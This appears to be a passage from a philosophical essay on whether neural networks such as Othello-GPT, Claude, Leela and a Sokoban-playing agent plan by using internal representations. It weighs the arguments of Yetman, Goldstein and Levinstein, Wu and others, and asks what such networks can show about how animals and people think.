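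Degenaar and Myin suggest that people learn to think by using public symbols and can later exercise the skill without any symbols, external or internal. The first half of this suggestion seems to fit language models unusually well, since they learn almost everything from text. The second half fits less well, because when Claude answers "Austin" at once, without writing "Texas", a distinct internal state takes the place of the written word. Researchers can swap that state for another, as they might swap one word for another. Degenaar and Myin could still say that the state only helps to produce a response and isn't about Texas, but they could not say that the skill, at least in this model, works without an internal substitute for the symbol.

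Coconut, a system developed at Meta, reuses its own intermediate results without writing them down. Turing Post's *Latent reasoning* explains that Coconut takes the state from which it would normally choose a word and feeds it back into the network as the next input. Each step therefore gets a new pass through the network, as it does when a model writes out its reasoning, but produces no words that anyone else could read. A written word commits the model to one choice, whereas the returned state can keep several possibilities open. In some planning tasks, Coconut seemed to consider several options before settling on one. If it can do this without writing, then part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from running the network again on its own result, and a public symbol is only one way to carry that result between passes.

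## What philosophers conclude from such networks

Philosophers who write about representation in neural networks seldom discuss planning. Many of them rely on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on millions of transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each transcript lists the players' moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". The network was never given the rules or shown a board, yet it learned to continue the transcripts with legal moves. Researchers could then use probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The board position is absent from the network's input, but the moves so far determine it completely, so the network is tracking the current state of the game rather than looking ahead.

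### Ruling out a look-up table

Yetman argues that language models sometimes use representations because the main alternative, memorising answers and looking them up, fails in important cases. A lookup table returns only the answers stored in it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. When researchers retrained Othello-GPT without a quarter of the possible games, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, even though many of the positions had not appeared in its training data.

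Yetman's other example concerns colours. Researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numbers computers use for those colours, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers scrambled the pairs at random. They then shifted all the pairs systematically, so that every pair was new but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, which suggests it relied on those relations.

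Yetman concludes that representations are the only plausible explanation left. But the sonar network without hidden units is a counterexample to this inference, because it classified about three quarters of new echoes correctly with no table of echoes and, by the usual criterion, no representations.

Yetman also equates look-up tables with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Yetman argues that anything more powerful needs a memory it can write to and read from, and that such a memory is a clear case of representation. However, a finite automaton with two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", can work out the parity of a string of any length, which no finite table could do. Its state also carries information about bits it has already read, so even this simple machine has something that might count as a stand-in for them.

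The interventions on Othello-GPT are better evidence. When researchers changed the network's internal state for one disc from "mine" to "yours", its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But the network didn't always depend on the board. Late in a game, it often computed its move before it computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then.

Yetman does not discuss any studies of planning, and the proposed conditions cover only states that describe how things are. But a plan can also be an instruction. If the Sokoban network's "box right" channel is active at a square, this could be a prediction that the box will go right or a command to push it that way. Probes can read the box's later movement from the channel in either case, so it carries the information Yetman requires. If the planned route goes through a wall, however, the plan is false as a prediction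 but only impossible to follow as an instruction.

Zina Ward has proposed a test for telling instructions, which are representations, from mere triggers. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, a state that makes something happen is a representation if it is not tied to any one behaviour. Claude's "rabbit" feature seems to pass, because it led to different wordings in different poems and once to "a timid hare".

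### Five conditions from rival theories

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from several philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

| Condition on representations | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|
| They carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from activations |
| They cause behaviour | Changing the decoded board changes the predicted moves |
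| They interact as in ordinary reasoning | Networks learn general methods that work on new cases |
| Their relations mirror relations in the world | Models extend what they know about some colours to others |
| They arose through selection | Training keeps weights that reduce error |

Their example of a general method is a network that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. After much more training, it developed a procedure that places the numbers on a circle and adds them by moving around it. It then answered new questions correctly, and the memorised answers disappeared from the network.

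Goldstein and Levinstein discuss planning directly, citing Claude's rhymes and its two-step recall as evidence that representations combine into chains that drive behaviour. The finding about rhymes is narrower than they suggest, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

They also cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. It was as if someone dealt cards from one of several decks and sometimes switched decks out of sight, so that an observer could only estimate which deck was in use. The networks' activations formed a pattern that matched an ideal observer's estimates and carried information about more than the next item in the sequence. This information, like the successor representations described earlier, need not involve a plan.

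Goldstein and Levinstein admit that some results count against their view. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks the board but may still choose moves by thousands of narrow rules. They also allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of their conditions to a small degree. They don't think representations are enough for a mind, because beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. A programming agent may write a plan and follow it for many steps, but a user sets its goal, and slightly different wording can change what it does. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

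Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods for matching a network's internal states with beliefs, desires or intentions are "too fragile". Their objection counts against inferring from the "rabbit" feature that Claude intends to write about a rabbit. It counts less against the weaker claim that the feature stands in for the upcoming word.

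John Krakauer and William Ramsey, writing about brains, raise a more general objection. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they argue that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator", a link in a causal chain, as by calling it a representation. They want stronger evidence, such as evidence of how later computations use the state. The networks differ widely by this standard. The Sokoban network extends its routes, weakens those that reach dead ends, and stores some pushes for later, whereas Llama's answer doesn't depend on the rhyme information at its line break.

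The conclusion also depends on whose concept of representation is used. Poldrack (2021) notes that neuroscientists commonly use the word for systematic relationships between neural activity and features of the outside world, and are largely unaware of the philosophical debates. Sprevak and Fallon report that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster also distinguish cognitive science's concept from AI's, which has different requirements for content, error and use. Engineers and cognitive scientists can therefore agree that a network has representations but mean different things.

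### Intelligence without content

Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske and more recently Grzankowski, hold that a system is intelligent only if it has states with content and the content helps cause its behaviour. On this view, a chess network's good moves don't show that it is intelligent, because the moves could have the wrong kind of cause. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, rejects both requirements.

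*Rethinking intelligence* points out that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, including Brooks, have defined intelligence in ways that don't depend on a strong notion of representation. It also draws on Egan's view that researchers assign content for practical reasons. If intelligence required content to cause behaviour, and content never does, then not even people would be intelligent. The paper proposes judging intelligence by a system's success, the complexity of its mechanism and the conditions under which it learns. By these criteria, language models are less intelligent than people in some respects, since they need far more examples than children do and learn less flexibly.

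This is a reasonable way to separate intelligence from the dispute about content, but it doesn't answer Clark and Toribio's question about how to explain behaviour. Success doesn't distinguish Claude's couplet from the one Gemma-2-2B improvised. The complexity of the mechanism might, but researchers would then have to describe what the mechanism does, and "a state for the coming word" is a useful description. *Rethinking intelligence* allows for such descriptions, accepting that representation may be an important explanatory concept even if content has no causal power. It cites the work on Othello-GPT but no experiment on planning.

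### Structure without content

Radical enactivists can accept the results of every experiment on the Sokoban network and still deny that its channels are about boxes, since the network has never taken part in a linguistic practice. The case of language models is less clear, because they learn from the products of such practices. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that these models have content that doesn't depend on how people interpret them, and that they need no body or senses to have it. A radical enactivist could reply that learning from a practice's records is different from taking part in it, just as reading every transcript of a parliament's debates doesn't make someone a member. But models now answer questions and accept corrections in millions of conversations, so the enactivist would have to explain what counts as taking part.

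Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence* (2022), offer an ecological interpretation of some networks. They begin with Daniel Dennett's objection to theories that parts of the brain send one another coded messages. A dot means "E" only to someone who already knows Morse code. If perceiving requires decoding messages from the world, the brain must know the code before it can perceive anything, so it can't have learned the code through perception. Dennett said that such theories take out a loan of intelligence, because they assume an intelligent reader without explaining one.

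Autoencoders seem not to need a code supplied in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer, for example reproducing 100 numbers from only 10. It can succeed only by finding regularities in the input, and one could say that it invents its own code. Davies-Barton and colleagues grant this description but prefer another, based on the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who used "information" to mean the structure in the light, sound and chemicals surrounding an observer. On this account, the network becomes attuned to structure that is already there, and the brain may do the same without any code.

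Their proposal suits the sonar network, which responds to patterns in an echo it is receiving. It is harder to apply to planning, which involves states that don't yet exist, whereas an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its current input. They wrote before the studies of planning in Leela, Claude and the Sokoban agent. Attunement to the board can't by itself explain why the Sokoban agent escapes the corridor trap only after waiting, so the ecological account would also have to describe what happens inside the agent during the wait.

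The networks do, however, support the idea that no intelligent reader is necessary. No part of Claude has to know in advance that a certain activation pattern means Texas. Training adjusted the layers that produce the pattern together with the layers that respond to it, so they came to fit each other. Representationalists can accept this too, and use it to answer Dennett's objection.

### How a first representation could arise

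In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that neither side can explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. Wu is concerned with states that are directed at something, that the system uses in ways that depend on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards and not only an observer's. Wu distinguishes these states from statistical encodings, which are tuned to regularities in data, and says that even a very complex encoding may lack content.

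According to Wu, the main theories of how a system comes to represent things assume at some point that it already does. Dretske, for example, proposed that a state which merely indicates something becomes a representation of it by acquiring, during learning, the function of indicating it. Wu objects that a system can acquire such a function only if it already has the right organisation, which is part of what the theory was supposed to explain. Wu finds the same problem in enactivism, so rejecting inner representations doesn't avoid it. Wu proposes no replacement theory and concludes only that it is unclear whether language models ever came to represent things. The argument doesn't rest on experiments about planning.

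The best reply may be that networks make the transition, if there is one, unusually easy to observe. Their weights usually start out random, and researchers can save a copy at every stage of training. They watched a network trained on clock arithmetic change from memorising answers to calculating them, and could describe that change without mentioning content. Wu could accept this history and still ask when and why a state in the network began to be about numbers.

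Researchers can look for stand-ins without answering that question first, just as biologists could identify living things long before they could explain how life began. Wu also allows that existing theories may be right about the things they were designed to explain. The requirement that a system be wrong by its own standards is more useful for now, as it can be tested. Leela has no obvious way to meet it, because it chooses a move in a single pass. The Sokoban network comes closer, since it weakens a route that has run into a wall.

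### What a working example establishes

None of these positions settles what we can learn about animals and people from networks. The most modest inference is that if a network performs a task with stand-ins, the task can be performed that way. This requires only that the network's states really are stand-ins, which interventions can support. A single case is enough, even an atypical one. The Sokoban agent is a good example because nobody programmed its routes or its method of revising them.

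The conclusion that an animal could work the same way also depends on the premise that a brain could learn and run a similar procedure. Leela trained on an enormous number of positions, and its layers can exchange information between any two squares. An animal has far less experience of any one task, and its brain is built differently. The premise would be more plausible if there were evidence that a network could learn the procedure from a realistic amount of experience, using only connections like those in a brain.

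Even then, we would know only that the animal could work this way. A calculator and a child can both multiply 13 by 12, but we can't learn how the child does it by studying the calculator's circuits. Researchers would have to look for the same signs in the animal. If a monkey plans a route by extending it step by step, for instance, it should need more time for longer routes, as the Sokoban agent did, even when the choice at the start looks the same. Researchers could then record and disturb the monkey's brain activity to see whether a state that represents a later step guides the first one.

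### When agreement between networks counts

A bolder inference draws on several systems. If networks with different designs, trained on different tasks, all develop stand-ins, then perhaps stand-ins are a natural solution to representation-hungry problems, and evolution would likely have found them too. This inference also needs the premise that the networks developed stand-ins independently, and did so because of the tasks rather than something else they have in common.

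Suppose training is equally likely to produce a method with stand-ins or one without. If five networks learned independently, all five would have stand-ins only one time in 32, so finding that they did would be good evidence that the task favours stand-ins. But if their shared training data determined the result for all five, they would all have stand-ins half the time, and five cases would be no better evidence than one.

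Language models are open to this objection because people wrote most of the text they learn from. Poets often choose a rhyme before finishing the line, so the line leads up to its last word. A model that learns to predict such lines is learning to imitate the results of human planning. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point when they defend language models against the charge of having no connection with the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's states. This causal chain also connects the model's states with the minds of the people who wrote about cats.

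Leela has a similar problem, since its look-ahead may reflect the human-designed search that supplied its training targets. The Sokoban agent is the best case for independence because it learned from rewards, without human text or the results of a search, although its board-shaped memory helped somewhat.

The objection has limits, because the training data contain the results of planning but not the inner states that produced them. A poem shows that a line ends in "rabbit", but not when the poet thought of the word. Gemma-2-2B also learned from human writing, yet it improvised its couplet. Imported structure may therefore explain why a network has to predict lines that suit their endings, but not how it does so. The objection also does not affect the more modest inference from a single working example, since a stand-in acquired by imitation can still guide a network's behaviour.

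The cases also agree less than the inference requires. Most of the language models tested don't rely on the line break for their rhyme, and the models that learned invented facts about Russ and Hay failed to connect them without writing out their reasoning. Researchers also tend to look for stand-ins where they expect to find them, as Jenner and colleagues did when they selected puzzles. Better evidence would come from training many networks with different designs, starting weights and sources of feedback on the same task, and reporting how many develop stand-ins and how many succeed without them. Some networks should learn only from success and failure, without human examples or a memory designed for the task.

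### Whether the task requires a stand-in

The strongest conclusion one could draw from such networks is that the task can't be done without stand-ins. This assumes that every alternative would fail, which no number of successful networks with stand-ins can establish. Clark and Toribio did not draw this conclusion, and neither does Yetman, who writes that it is "not conceptually true" that a system which behaves like us must use representations. Goldstein and Levinstein also make a weaker claim, that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text.

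A proof could supply the premise. The proof that no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or is the right kind, because it rules out every possible choice of weights. But it shows only that the network must recode its input, and a recoding need not be a stand-in. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers many more systems, but the agent need not consult the model that the theorem guarantees.

As Yetman notes, a table can reproduce any finite function, so any task with finitely many inputs and fixed answers can in principle be done by lookup. A claim of necessity must therefore include some limit on memory, time or experience. In the ring of nine rooms, a table covering every combination of open and closed doors needed 36,864 entries. With 30 rooms it would need about 934 billion, whereas a list of doors would need only 30. A small agent that answers correctly for every combination can't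 be using the table.

The agent might still not need an internal list. If all the doors are in view, it could trace both routes with its eyes and take the shorter open one, using the world as its own model, as Brooks recommended. If the doors are out of sight and nothing else nearby indicates which are closed, the agent can choose reliably only if it has kept that information from an earlier visit. This nearly proves that something inside the agent has to vary with the doors. An anti-representationalist can accept this and still deny that the lasting state has content, so proving that the agent needs the state would not prove that it needs a representation in the philosopher's full sense.
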